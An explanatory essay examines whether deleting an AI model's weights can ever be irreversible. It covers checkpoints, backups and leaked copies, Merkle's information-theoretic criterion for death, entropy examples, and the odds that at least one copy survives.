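# Whether deleting an AI model's weights is ever irreversible

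## What model weights are and what deleting them does

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Together with the architecture (the plan of calculations that uses the weights) and the code that runs it, they determine how the model responds to any input. The language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT have from about a billion to a few trillion weights. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. A company that deletes its file can no longer run the model, and whether anyone can recover the file depends on what else has survived.

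### From data to weights

Open-1B, a small language model that the company Gensyn released in 2026, is a convenient example because *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) discloses everything that went into it.

A model's architecture fixes how many weights it has, 1.61 billion for Open-1B, and a random number generator gives each one a starting value close to zero. The training program then takes a batch of text, cut into tokens (words or fragments of words), and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. It measures the error in the predictions, works out whether a slightly higher or lower value of each weight would have reduced it, and moves every weight a small way in the better direction. The part of the program that sets the size of these moves is called the optimizer. Open-1B went through this cycle 80,957 times, over 400 billion tokens. On text kept out of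 training, its error fell from 6.59 to 2.58 on a logarithmic scale, roughly the difference between guessing among 730 equally likely next tokens and guessing among 13. Training used about 250 tokens per weight, so the finished file is far too small to be a copy of the text.

The training recipe is everything that produced the weights: the data and their order, the code, the settings, the random seeds, and the order in which the hardware did its arithmetic. A seed is a number that starts a random number generator, and the same generator started from the same seed always gives the same sequence. Open-1B uses a single seed, 42, for both the starting weights and the shuffling of the documents. The order of the arithmetic matters because computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum. For this reason, Donaghy and colleagues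 point out, someone who faithfully repeats an ordinary published recipe still ends up with slightly different weights.

Training a model takes weeks, and machines fail during that time, so developers save checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights. They often save the optimizer's state too (the running averages used to calculate the next weight updates). Open-1B has a checkpoint for every 100 steps. If its developers had deleted only the final file, the checkpoint from step 80,900 would have been 57 steps behind it, or about 45 minutes of training at the original speed.

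Open-1B stores each of its 1.61 billion weights in 16 bits, or 2 bytes, so the finished file is about 3.2 gigabytes, the size of a downloaded film. A full checkpoint also includes two 32-bit numbers that the optimizer keeps for each weight, which add almost 13 gigabytes and bring the total to about 16.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released a much larger model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. It is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download the weights. Leung (2026), in *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*, called it the largest open-weight model in the world at the time. It has 2.8 trillion weights, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the download at 1.56 terabytes. That is more than 480 times the size of Open-1B, but it still fits on one portable hard drive.

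Moonshot AI stores K3's weights in a 4-bit format, which makes the model smaller than it would otherwise be. The Chinese news site IT之家 reports that the successor, K3.1 Pro, which has the same number of weights, takes up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits and 1.4 at 4 bits (*月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). One model can thus exist as several files of different sizes. Someone who deletes the 16-bit file but overlooks a 4-bit version destroys the exact weights and keeps a version that will often behave much the same.

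### Model, instance and conversation

To run a model's weights, a computer also needs the architecture, the tokenizer (the table that turns text into numbered tokens and back) and inference code, the program that carries out the calculations. These parts are small. Seven configuration and code files published with K3's weights on Hugging Face, the site where developers publish models, total about 69 kilobytes. They are also easier to replace than the weights. Moonshot AI gives instructions for loading K3's weights into three different inference programs, and a competent programmer could write a fourth from a description of the architecture, but nobody could recreate the 2.8 trillion numbers in the weights that way.

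When a company offers a model to the public, it loads the weights into the memory of many machines, and each running copy is called an instance. Stopping an instance clears the weights from that machine's memory but leaves the stored file unchanged. An instance that is already running can continue for a time after someone deletes the stored file, because it has its own copy of the weights in memory.

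A conversation usually doesn't change a model's weights. The instructions for K3 on Hugging Face give an example. A user asks for three random numbers. The model lists five in its reasoning and gives the first three, and the user then asks for the other two. The model can supply them only because the developer's program sends it the whole earlier exchange, including the reasoning, along with the new question. Without that text, the two numbers would be lost even though every weight is intact. Either a conversation or a model can therefore be lost without the other.

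### Five acts that people call deletion

When a company says it has removed a model, it may mean any of five actions. Claude Sonnet 3.6, which the American company Anthropic has retired, can serve as an example of all five, although according to Anthropic only the mildest has happened to it.

The mildest act is ending public access. Anthropic says in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) that it retires models because the cost of keeping them available grows roughly in proportion to their number. Users of Sonnet 3.6 can no longer send it questions, but its weights stayed in storage, and Anthropic has pledged to keep the weights of every model it has released publicly for at least as long as the company exists. The terms for ending access can confuse outsiders because companies use them differently, and they don't indicate whether the weights still exist. According to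 the vale.rocks essay *AI Model History is Being Lost*, OpenAI calls a model "deprecated" once nobody can use it, while Anthropic calls such a model "retired" and uses "deprecated" for one that existing users can still reach.

If an engineer deleted Sonnet 3.6's weights from a single server, copies might remain on other machines that had served the model and in the company's backups, and the checkpoints from training would still exist. Even on that server, ordinary deletion usually removes only the record of where the file is, and the data stay on the disk until something overwrites them.

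A more thorough developer would delete every copy it controls. The difficulty is mostly in keeping track of them, since they include the final weights, the checkpoints, the versions rounded to fewer bits, the versions given extra training, the backups and the copies in the memory of any instance still running. If Anthropic deleted all of these for Sonnet 3.6, it could no longer run the model. It would still have the recipe, and any copy held by a thief or an outside hosting company would remain. The same effort would achieve almost nothing for an open-weight model such as K3, since anyone could have downloaded the file.

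Destroying every copy anywhere is different because it depends on other people. No one can inspect every disk, so a company that claimed to have done this for Sonnet 3.6 would be stating a belief about what others have stored. If it were right, no file with the model's weights would exist, but the data, code, settings and seeds would remain, along with much of what the model had produced. For example, Anthropic interviewed Sonnet 3.6 about its deployment and preferences before retiring it, and the company has committed to preserving the records of such interviews along with the weights.

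The final step is to destroy the training recipe as well, which a developer can do only in part. Roughly 80% of Open-1B's training data came from the web, which no developer can delete. The developer can destroy its own selection of documents, their order, the code, the seeds and the logs of the run. If Sonnet 3.6's weights and recipe were destroyed in this way, the remaining traces would be scattered across conversations that users had saved, published test scores, and perhaps a hash and some later models that had learned from its answers.

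A hash is a short fingerprint that a standard formula computes from a file. SHA-256, a common formula, produces a hash of 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters, however large the file is. Changing one bit of the file produces a completely different hash. For example, yujiepan's *kimi-linear / model.safetensors*, a weight file on Hugging Face, takes up 11.7 megabytes, while the record containing its hash takes up 133 bytes.

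A hash may outlive its file because copies of it end up in version histories, download logs and release notes, and someone deleting terabytes of weights has little reason to hunt for them. Some developers publish hashes on purpose, as Donaghy and colleagues did for every training step of Open-1B. Nobody can rebuild the weights from the hash alone, because a vast number of possible files share each hash. There are about 2 to the power of 26 billion possible files of Open-1B's size, but only 2 to the power of 256 possible hashes.

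If someone finds a candidate copy of the weights on an old disk or produces one in a new training run, they can compare its hash with the original's. The comparison shows, with practical certainty, whether the candidate is bit-exact, meaning identical to the original in every bit. It doesn't measure similarity, so a 4-bit version of the same model fails just as an unrelated file would.

### Four routes back, and who cares about them

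A deleted model can return in four ways. Someone may still have a copy. The storage device may retain traces of the file, or an encrypted version may survive somewhere. The developer may repeat the training process and get the same weights, which is known as re-derivation. Or someone may build an approximation from what remains of the model, such as its recorded answers or other models descended from it. K3 already has such a descendant. According to IT之家, Moonshot AI made K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, so K3.1 Pro's weights, which began as K3's, would survive the deletion of K3.

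Ending public access or removing one file closes none of these routes. Destroying every copy rules out recovery from surviving copies and, if the destruction is thorough, from traces. Re-derivation stays possible until the recipe is gone too. None of the five acts prevents approximation from saved answers and descendants, which were never copies of the weights.

People have different reasons to care whether a deleted model can be recovered. Anthropic lists the welfare of models among its reasons for caution about retirement, and calls it the most speculative of them: models might have preferences or experiences of moral weight that retirement affects. If they do, it matters whether a deleted model could be brought back. The company says that by keeping weights it avoids "irreversibly closing any doors", which assumes that deleting them would be irreversible. A developer who deletes a model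 because it could help someone build a weapon needs it to stay deleted, and an approximate copy that kept the dangerous skill would be nearly as bad as the original. Similarly, a company that a court orders to destroy a model may be able to comply and then train it again if it keeps the training recipe.

Historians need the original model. ChatGPT launched in 2022 on a model fine-tuned (trained further for a particular use) from GPT-3.5. According to an essay on vale.rocks, the public can no longer use that model, so outsiders cannot run new tests on it or compare it with its successors. In the essay's view, projects that replicate older models, such as GPT-Neo from the research group EleutherAI, are no substitute, because a replica is not an archive of the original. A close replica of the first ChatGPT would therefore be of limited use to a historian, but an equally close replica of a deleted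 model that advised on weapons would mean the deletion had seriously failed.

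## Three meanings of irreversible, and the definition of information-theoretic death

The historian and the developer who deletes a dangerous model disagree about how close a copy must be to count as recovering the original. The strictest standard is a bit-exact copy of the weights. Under that standard, "irreversible" has three precise meanings, and it is easy to prove one and claim another.

### Means, computation and evidence

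A deletion is practically irreversible when nobody now has the means, access or money to recover the weights. Suppose the last copy of Open-1B is on a hard drive that has stopped working, and the owner can't afford to have it repaired. The weights can't be recovered now, but they could be if the repair became cheaper or a richer owner paid for it.

A deletion is computationally irreversible when the surviving evidence is enough to determine the weights, but no feasible computation could recover them. For example, suppose a developer deletes a tiny model with a hundred 2-bit weights, 200 bits in all, but the file's SHA-256 hash survives. There are far more possible hashes than files of that length, so the chance that any other such file shares the surviving hash is about one in 70 quadrillion, and the hash almost certainly matches only the deleted file. Finding that file would mean hashing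 candidates until one matched, and a machine that tried a billion billion files a second would need more than 10^34 years to try them all. Nobody knows a shortcut, though nobody has proved that none exists. A more common case is an encrypted copy of a model whose key is lost.

A deletion is information-theoretically irreversible when the surviving evidence is consistent with more than one possible set of weights, so no amount of computation could determine which was the original.

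A deletion that meets either of the two stronger definitions is also practically irreversible, since nobody can get the weights back today. But a practically irreversible deletion may not meet either of them, because a developer that reports being unable to restore a model is describing only what it can do itself, and someone with better equipment might still succeed.

### How much the evidence leaves open

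The surviving evidence is everything left after a deletion that bears on what the weights were, including logs, hashes, partial copies, saved answers and general facts such as the size of the file. In information theory, the conditional entropy H(W|E) measures, in bits, how much uncertainty about the weights W remains given the evidence E. If the evidence leaves N equally likely files, H(W|E) is the base-2 logarithm of N, which is the number of yes-or-no questions it would take to settle which file was the original.

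When some files are likelier than others, the formula for a particular body of evidence e is

H(W|E = e) = −Σ p(w|e) log₂ p(w|e),

where the sum runs over every possible file w and p(w|e) is the probability of that file given the evidence. With two candidates, one of them 90% likely to be the original, this comes to 0.47 bits instead of the full bit that an even choice would give. H(W|E) itself is the average of this figure over all the evidence that might have survived. After an actual deletion, the figure that matters is the one for the evidence that did survive.

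A model with eight weights of 2 bits each illustrates the measure. Every weight is 0, 1, 2 or 3, and the file is 16 bits long, so there are 2^16, or 65,536, possible files. Suppose the weights were 3, 0, 2, 1, 1, 3, 0 and 1, which in binary is 1100 1001 0111 0001. The developer deletes every copy but overlooks a log containing a 4-bit checksum, which is similar to a hash but much cruder. The program that computed it stacked the four groups of 4 bits in rows, then recorded a 1 for each column with an odd number of ones and a 0 for each column with an even number, giving 0011.

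Someone who finds the log can rule out every file with a different checksum. There are 2^12 ways to choose the first three groups, and the checksum then determines the fourth, so 4,096 files remain. (Other kinds of 4-bit checksum typically leave about 4,096 too.) If all the files were equally likely to begin with, H(W|E) is 12 bits and the best possible guess has a 1 in 4,096 chance of being right, which a faster computer doesn't improve.

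| Evidence that survives | Files still possible | Bits left open |
|---|---|---|
| The size of the file | 65,536 | 16 |
| The size and the checksum | 4,096 | 12 |
| The size, the checksum and the first three weights | 64 | 6 |
| The size, the checksum and the first seven weights | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, no copy of the file exists and the eighth weight isn't recorded anywhere, but anyone with the other seven weights and the checksum can work out that it was 1. Evidence that only repeats other evidence doesn't narrow down the possible files, so a second log with the same checksum would still leave 4,096 of them. A saved answer from the model does narrow them down, because it rules out every file that would have answered differently.

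Open-1B's file is about 26 billion bits long, and a surviving SHA-256 hash provides at most 256 bits of information about it, or one part in a hundred million. The uncertainty about the file is less than 26 billion bits even without the hash, because training produces some patterns of weights far more readily than others, but it is hard to estimate how much less. If the complete training recipe survives, down to the order of the arithmetic, it can produce only one file, so H(W|E) is zero even if nobody has a copy.

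### Merkle's criterion

The best-known definition of irreversible loss in terms of information was written for people. It appears in a 1992 paper in *Medical Hypotheses* by the American cryptographer Ralph Merkle on whether cryonics could work. Cryonics is the practice of storing legally dead people at very low temperatures in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Its supporters have an interest in a stricter definition of death, because the people they store are already dead under the ordinary one.

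Merkle (1994), in a longer version of the paper, pointed out that doctors' criteria for death had changed with every advance in treatment, and called for a definition that would stay the same. He proposed asking whether the information that makes up a person still exists. He added that similar definitions were already familiar in the cryonics literature.

Merkle's later web page *Information-Theoretic Death* reprints the 1992 wording beside a revised one. Both versions have two clauses. Under the first, which might be called the disruption clause, a person is dead if the structures encoding memory and personality are "so disrupted that it is no longer possible in principle to recover them". Under the second, the inference clause, a person is not dead if it is feasible in principle to infer the state of their memory and personality, and therefore to restore them.

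The two versions differ in the inference clause. Under the 1992 version, a person is alive if the brain's structures are "sufficiently intact" for the inference. The later page requires only that the inference be feasible, whatever evidence it starts from. The change hardly matters for humans, because evidence outside the brain, such as diaries and photographs, does very little to narrow down what is in it.

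An object can be dead under the disruption clause but not under the inference clause if someone could infer it from something other than its own remains. Suppose the developer of the eight-weight model grinds up the only disk that held it, while a notebook in another building still has the first seven weights and the checksum. The model is dead under the disruption clause because the structures that encoded it are beyond recovery, but not under the inference clause, because its full state can be worked out from the notebook. The argument that a retrainable model never dies depends on this difference between the clauses.

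The gap closes if "recover" includes rebuilding from any evidence at all. *Cryonics, Cryptography, and Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Merkle, 1994) comes close to this reading. It equates final death with the loss of information about where the body's molecules should go, and notes that a nerve cell is only one of several sources of information about its own connections. For example, when a crush injury severs a nerve fibre, the sheath around it may remain and mark the route, though that evidence is still inside the body.

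The broad reading suits files better than people. Some people would regard a person rebuilt atom by atom as a duplicate, so Merkle suggests keeping the original molecules in a molecular "filing cabinet" until the repair. This problem doesn't arise for a file, because a bit-exact copy from any source does everything the original did. The definition of information-theoretic irreversibility above therefore considers all the surviving evidence, not just the remains of the disk.

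Merkle's example of information-theoretic death is a person who has a heart attack and is then cremated. He notes that burning a structure and stirring the ashes is also a common way to destroy classified documents. His contrasting example is a computer that falls from a seventh-floor window onto concrete. It stops working at once, but the magnetic pattern on its disk is intact, so with enough effort someone could repair it with its memory and "personality" complete. The 1994 paper on cryptography adds that a computer's short-term memory would probably not survive such rough treatment. For an AI model, the fall would end a running instance and any conversation held only in memory, but leave the stored weights intact. Dissolving the computer in acid, the same paper's example of final loss, would destroy the weights as well.

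These examples assume that no future technology will ever read the ashes, which no experiment today could confirm. Merkle says explicitly that this claim rests on current theories of physical law and would need revisiting if they changed. For example, some kinds of time travel, if they proved possible, could reverse information-theoretic death. The criterion therefore depends on present physics but not on present technology. The same is true of H(W|E), which can be calculated once the evidence is listed, but what belongs on the list depends on what it is physically possible to measure. The criterion would be useless for telling a shredded disk from an intact one if it counted information as surviving wherever physics preserves it. On one reading, physics never loses information, so ash, smoke and escaping heat together still determine what burned, and no loss could ever meet the criterion.

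To apply the criterion to people, Merkle has to assume that a mind is a particular instance of a brain, that the brain obeys physical law, and that a finite number of bits can describe any physical object of limited size. These assumptions are unnecessary for weights, which are already bits. But the criterion is harder to apply to AI models in another respect, because a model may not be the kind of thing that can die. The essay *Does Personal Identity Survive Cryopreservation?* words the criterion broadly enough to cover "any cognitive structure capable of constituting a person", which would include an AI model only if a model could be a person.

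Merkle's criterion requires memory and personality to survive, but not a bit-exact brain. A living brain constantly replaces its molecules, and its cells get about one amino acid in 10,000 wrong when they build proteins, so Merkle argues that a restoration may neglect changes on that scale. H(W|E), which measures uncertainty about the exact weights, is therefore a stricter test than his criterion. The entropy of the features of the model that matter, given the evidence, would be a closer match, and it can be zero even when H(W|E) is large.

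Suppose the eight-weight model's behaviour depends only on whether its first weight is zero, and we know from a saved answer that it was not zero. We can then answer every question about how the model behaves, although most of the other weights remain unknown. Behaviour is therefore never harder to recover than the weights, and is often easier.

### Why a list of every file is not a recovery

Merkle's phrase "in principle" creates a difficulty. If recovery may use unlimited computing power, any deleted file can be recovered by printing every string of bits of the right length, so no file would ever count as lost. For the eight-weight model, a short program can do this in a fraction of a second, and the original is among the 65,536 files it prints. With unlimited time, the same method would produce Open-1B, along with every other 3.2-gigabyte file.

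The list is useless because the program uses no evidence about the original file and would produce the same list whichever file the developer had deleted. Recovery has to mean a procedure that takes the surviving evidence and returns a single file that is very likely to be the original. Given the checksum, the best such procedure succeeds with probability 1 in 4,096. Given the checksum and seven weights, it always succeeds.

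Listing is useful when there is a way to test each entry. Merkle models this test on codebreaking, where the original message has patterns that a wrong solution lacks. In English, "e" is more common than "b", so a decoding in which all letters are equally frequent is almost certainly wrong. A simple cipher that shifts every letter the same number of places along the alphabet has only 25 keys, so a codebreaker can try them all and keep the one that produces English text.

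Even here there can be too little evidence. The five letters FKHHU decode to "cheer" if the sender moved each letter three places forward in the alphabet, and to "jolly" if the sender moved each 22 places. Both are English words, so no amount of computing can determine which one the sender meant. A message of a few sentences would be enough to tell, because only one key would turn all of it into English.

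The amount of evidence needed is easy to estimate for a file with a checksum. If the checksum has k bits, the number of wrong files that match it by chance is roughly the number of possible files divided by 2^k. For the eight-weight model, a 4-bit checksum leaves about 4,096 wrong matches and a 16-bit checksum leaves about one. With 32 bits, the chance that any wrong file matches is only about 1 in 65,000, so the checksum identifies the original weights for practical purposes.

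The same arithmetic applies to the hash of Open-1B's weights. The hash can confirm a candidate identified by other evidence, such as a file on an old disk, but it cannot pick the weights out of the full list of candidates.

A codebreaker can check whether a decrypted message is good English, and the rough equivalent for weights is checking whether the model works. Almost every random string of 26 billion bits would predict text no better than an untrained model, so this test would rule out nearly all the possible files. It would still leave far more than one. Training Open-1B again with a seed other than 42 would produce different weights and probably a model about as good. Both models would pass the test, as would every other competent model of that size and design. Passing therefore shows that a file is a good model, but it takes more evidence to show that it is the deleted one.

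### A burned scroll and a lost play

The Herculaneum scrolls illustrate these distinctions. When Vesuvius erupted in 79 AD, it turned the papyrus rolls in a villa at Herculaneum to charcoal. Eighteenth-century excavators found them too fragile to unroll. Attempts to open one of them, PHerc. 1667, damaged it further, and in the 1980s scholars gave it up as unreadable, according to Archaeology Magazine's *Entire Carbonized Herculaneum Scroll Virtually Unwrapped* (2026).

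In June 2026 a team announced that it had read all that is left of the roll without opening it. According to Vesuvius Challenge's *An entire Herculaneum scroll has been read for the first time* (2026), the team scanned the roll with high-resolution X-rays, reconstructed the wound sheet from the scan, flattened it on a computer and used machine learning to bring out faint traces of ink. This recovered the lower parts of some 22 columns of a Greek work on ethics, probably by a Stoic. The text had been practically irrecoverable for almost two thousand years, even though it had survived inside the roll.

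A sceptic could raise the enumeration problem here. Software trained to find Greek letters might find them where there are none, and a philologist might then complete the words. *Reading the Unreadable* (Radomski, 2026), an essay that uses the scrolls to argue for cryonics, argues that the redundancy of Greek guards against this, because researchers could discard a model that produced gibberish. But a plausible invention would also pass that test.

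The stronger check came from a second scroll, PHerc. Paris 4, part of which contestants had read in 2023. A later scan at higher resolution made the ink itself visible, and its position matched the 2023 reading one-to-one. If the software had made up the letters, there would be no reason for the ink to be in the same places. If the scribe had written something else, the ink would be in other places and the reading would be different, whereas a list of every possible text would be the same whatever the scribe wrote. The evidence is limited because the team itself reported the match, in a preprint, and on a different scroll from the one it read in full.

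Missing weights would be harder to fill in than missing letters in a Greek papyrus. A papyrologist can often guess a lost letter from its neighbours, but the last few bits of a lost weight are close to random even to someone who has all the other weights. Darwin (2026), in *Decompacting Identity*, likewise warns that the comparison between scrolls and preserved brains has "crucial limitations" that affect how to think about information loss.

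For centuries, Euripides' plays *Ino* and *Polyidus* survived only as a few fragments and plot summaries. That evidence narrowed the possibilities but came nowhere near determining the full text. Two classicists could each have written a different scene in Euripides' style and metre that fitted every fragment and summary, but neither would have recovered any of the lost text. A complete list of Greek strings would have contained both scenes along with the real one.

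In November 2022, Egyptian archaeologists excavated a papyrus at the ancient necropolis of Philadelphia, south of Cairo, according to University College Oxford's *New papyrus of lost Greek plays*. Harvard's *Unearthed papyrus contains lost scenes from Euripides' plays* (2024) reports that two scholars identified and deciphered 97 lines from two lost plays by Euripides. Pearse's *Fragments of two lost plays by Euripides discovered in Egypt* (2024) counts 98 lines and explains that the scholars identified the plays by searching a database of Greek literature. The search showed that 22 of the lines were a slightly different version of passages already known from the two plays, and the rest were new.

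The 22 lines connected an unknown document to a known original, as a surviving hash does for weights. A hash would have failed, however, because the known passages and the papyrus differ slightly. Such differences hardly matter in a literary text, since readers want the scene and can accept variant wordings, but someone trying to prove that a file is bit-exact can't accept any difference.

The papyrus also shows that failing to find evidence establishes little about whether it exists. Before 2022 the scenes were buried at Philadelphia, though a reasonable person would have said they were lost beyond recovery. H(W|E) was far lower than scholars had reason to think, because E includes all the evidence in the world, known or not. Anyone who declares a model information-theoretically gone is likewise claiming that no disk, log or archive in existence holds enough evidence to recover it.

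### Irreversible for whom, and from when

Practical irreversibility depends on the person, the date and the technology. One owner may be able to afford to repair a failed drive when another cannot, and the scroll that scholars gave up on in the 1980s became readable about four decades later. The Independent Cryonics Educators Program's *The various meanings of "death"* distinguishes this from permanence. If a patient has asked doctors not to resuscitate them and their heart stops, the loss of heartbeat is permanent because nobody will intervene, but it may still be reversible because intervention might have worked. Similarly, if a company keeps a sealed backup of a model and promises never to open it, the loss is permanent in this sense only for as long as the company keeps its promise.

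Computational irreversibility depends on the methods and machines that people have, now or in the foreseeable future. Confident claims about it have often been wrong. German scientists thought the Enigma cipher machine was unbreakable, but the Allies broke it. Merkle describes a similar machine with three rotors whose internal wiring the codebreaker doesn't know. The number of possible wirings has 80 digits, so nobody could try them all. Codebreakers instead gave each possible connection a probability, adjusted the probabilities slightly, and kept any change that made the decoded letters look less random. In the late 1970s, this method broke such machines on a small computer. A large number of possibilities is therefore weak evidence that nobody can find the right one, and a deletion that is computationally irreversible today may become reversible when someone thinks of a better method.

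Information-theoretic irreversibility does not depend on technology in this way, but it does depend on whose evidence one counts. The person with the notebook can reconstruct the eight-weight model exactly, so for them H(W|E) is zero. A thief who has seen only the checksum faces 4,096 possibilities and cannot narrow them down by computation, but could steal the notebook. The full definition avoids this dependence by counting all the evidence in the world. A developer worried about a particular thief can use a narrower version that counts only the evidence the thief could obtain, as long as the developer can specify what that is.

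Whether weights meet the definition also depends on the date, because H(W|E) can stay the same or rise over time but cannot fall. This follows from the data processing inequality. Tomorrow's evidence comes from today's and from events unrelated to the weights, so it cannot settle a question that all of today's evidence leaves open. The discovery of the Euripides papyrus fits this rule because it changed what scholars knew without adding to the evidence that existed.

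So something can become irrecoverable long after its deletion. Merkle mentions this possibility for cryonics, where a patient who thaws too early is lost at that moment, perhaps decades after legal death. The scroll PHerc. 1667 suffered the same kind of loss. It once stood 19 to 24 centimetres high, and its outer layers survived the eruption and seventeen centuries underground. According to the Vesuvius Challenge, people trying to read the scroll destroyed those layers when they tried to open it by hand in the nineteenth century, in 1969 and in the 1980s, leaving a core of about 8 centimetres. The words on the destroyed layers are gone unless another copy of the work turns up.

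The last useful evidence about a deleted model may disappear just as quietly. If someone throws out the notebook with the seven weights ten years after the developer ground up the disk, the number of possible files rises from one to 4,096 that day, even though the file itself was already gone. The person who threw out the notebook may never have heard of the model.

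## Backups, leaked files and copies held by others

The simplest way to recover deleted weights is from another copy of the file. One intact copy preserves every bit, so anyone who claims that a model is gone has to account for every place a copy might be. A commercial model usually has many such places, and its developer controls only some of them.

### Where the copies are

The first copies are the checkpoints saved during training. Open-1B's 809 checkpoints would take up about 13 terabytes if each included the optimizer's state, roughly 4,000 times the size of the final file. Developers of much larger models often keep only some of their checkpoints because of the cost, but those from late in training differ little from the finished model.

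Engineers copy the finished weights to long-term storage and to the machines that answer users' questions. Several AI companies also sell their models through the clouds of Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which puts copies on machines that another company runs. Some let customers install a model on their own equipment, and developers of open-weight models let anyone do so. Open-weight models run on the user's hardware, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains, so the developer has little insight into how people use them. The developer also can't know how many copies exist, because download counts don't include copies that people pass to each other.

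| Where a copy sits | Who can delete it | Why it may outlast a deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Training checkpoints | The developer | There may be hundreds, in folders nobody has listed |
| Replicated storage | The developer, through its storage provider | Replicas take time to clear |
| Snapshots, backups and archives | Whoever runs the backup system | Each has a fixed retention period |
| Serving machines | The developer or its cloud provider | The weights stay in memory, and often on a local disk |
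| Cloud partners | The partner | The partner has its own backups |
| Customers' own equipment | The customer | The developer relies on a contract |
| Public downloads | Each person who has the file | Nobody knows who they are |

Compressed and fine-tuned versions of the model can sit in all the same places, and each is a partial copy of the original.

### What happens after a delete command

A replicated storage system keeps several live copies of a file in sync so that the data survive the failure of one disk, but deleting the file deletes all of those copies. A backup is a copy of the data from an earlier time, and deleting the live file doesn't change it.

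Google Cloud rents storage and computing power to other companies. According to its *Data deletion on Google Cloud*, last updated in May 2024, it may replicate a customer's data within a region or around the world, depending on the customer's settings, and it backs up its live systems with daily, weekly and monthly snapshots. Deletion has four stages. The customer requests deletion, and Google aims to mark the data for deletion within 24 hours. A recovery period of up to 30 days may follow, in case the request was a mistake. Google then clears the data from its live systems, which generally takes about two months from the request. Backups made before the request expire on their normal schedule, and Google commits to finishing everything within about 180 days.

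Suppose an engineer deletes a model from Google Cloud on 1 January. The recovery period may run until 31 January, the live copies will probably be gone by early March, and the last backup may not expire until 30 June. Google may destroy the encryption key earlier, which would make the remaining copies unreadable. If it doesn't, readable copies of a dangerous model may remain until the summer, even if its developer announced in January that it had deleted the model.

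Google's deletion process covers only the data that the customer asked Google to delete. It doesn't remove copies in other accounts, with other providers or on a researcher's laptop. Many storage services also let customers block deletion for a set period to protect against ransomware and mistakes. An engineer who wants to delete such a file has to wait until the period ends.

### Models that stayed available

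Several developers have tried to limit or withdraw a model and failed because other people had copies. Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, on 24 February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the files on the message board 4chan. BitTorrent users download pieces of a file from one another, so there was no central server for Meta to shut down. Meta sent takedown requests, but the files continued to circulate.

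In late January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face, and people who tried it noticed that it resembled the models of the French company Mistral. On 31 January Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked an old Mistral model. The leak was partial, because the files contained a compressed version of the model and not the uncompressed weights. They also carried a watermark, a hidden mark that identifies where a copy came from. A watermark can help a company find out who leaked a file, but it doesn't help the company get the file back.

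Microsoft researchers released WizardLM-2 in April 2024 and deleted it a few hours later. In an apology dated 16 April, reproduced by Android Authority, the team said it had "accidentally missed" a required test for toxic output. By then several people had downloaded the model and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. The model therefore remained available to the public after Microsoft removed its own page for it.

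Another Microsoft case involved VibeVoice, a model released on 25 August 2025 that turns text into long recordings of natural-sounding speech. In a notice dated 5 September, Microsoft (2025) said that it had found people using the tool in ways that went against its stated purpose, and that it had removed the text-to-speech code. The weights of the largest version disappeared from Microsoft's Hugging Face page at about the same time. A mirror called *vibevoice-models*, which took the weights from another volunteer's copy, still offered them in May 2026. According to the mirror, Microsoft had published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and redistribute them, and the licence remains in force. The people who shared LLaMA had no such permission, but copies of its weights also remained available.

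By 2026 some people were copying open models as a precaution, before anyone had withdrawn them. *LibreAGI* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for users of the machine-learning software PyTorch, describes a members-only BitTorrent site for such models. At the end of November the site listed 33 items totalling about 936 gigabytes, 23 of them versions altered so that the model no longer refuses requests. The site's file hashes matched those of the originals, and all the original pages it linked to were still online on 1 December.

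Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* makes a bolder claim for a similar service, that its links "can never be taken down". That may be close to true of the links, but a BitTorrent download works only while one or more people online have the complete file between them. LibreAGI's rules reflect this weakness by giving members four times the usual credit for sharing a model that has only one copy left.

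These cases make models seem harder to delete than they are. People copied these models because they wanted them, and journalists wrote about them for the same reason. When a developer removes a model that nobody has downloaded, the file disappears with the page, as the forum post points out, and nobody writes an article about it.

### Losing files by accident

Organisations have also lost data that they wanted to keep. In December 2021 a backup system script meant to clear out old log files deleted about 77 terabytes of data, some 34 million files, from the storage of Kyoto University's supercomputer. The supplier, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, had replaced the script with a new version while the old one was still running. The computer continued partway through the new text without the settings it needed and deleted researchers' files instead of the logs. The loss affected 14 research groups,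 and the university could not restore the files of four of them from backup.

On 26 September 2025 a battery fire at a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, destroyed G-Drive, the online storage where many civil servants kept their work documents. G-Drive held 858 terabytes, enough for 550 copies of Kimi K3. Officials said the government had no backup elsewhere because the system was too large. Any spare copies on other disks in the same system burned with the rest. Civil servants had to look for their documents on their own computers, in old emails and on paper.

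Public examples of a major AI model lost in this way are hard to find, and companies have little reason to announce one. Neglect may be a more common cause than fire. The essay on vale.rocks raises the concern that developers, who change their models in quick, small steps, don't care enough to preserve each version and often don't preserve even the final one. It offers no evidence from inside the companies, but the suspicion is plausible for intermediate versions, which take up space and which few people see.

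### The chance that one copy survives

Suppose ten copies of a model exist, and someone who wants to destroy the model has a 95% chance of success with each. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all ten is 0.95^10, or about 0.60. At least one copy therefore survives with probability of about 0.40. With n copies and a probability p of destroying each, the chance that at least one survives is

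1 − p^n.

With 14 copies, at least one is more likely than not to survive, and with 100 the chance is 99.4%. To reduce that chance to 1% for ten copies, each attempt to destroy a copy would need to succeed about 99.9% of the time.

Copies rarely survive or fail independently, though. If all ten sit in one account, a single command may delete them together. In a simple model, a shared event destroys every copy with probability s. If that event doesn't happen, each copy is destroyed independently with the lower probability (0.95 − s)/(1 − s), which keeps its overall risk at 95%.

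| Chance of the shared event | Each copy's chance of destruction otherwise | Chance that at least one copy survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 |

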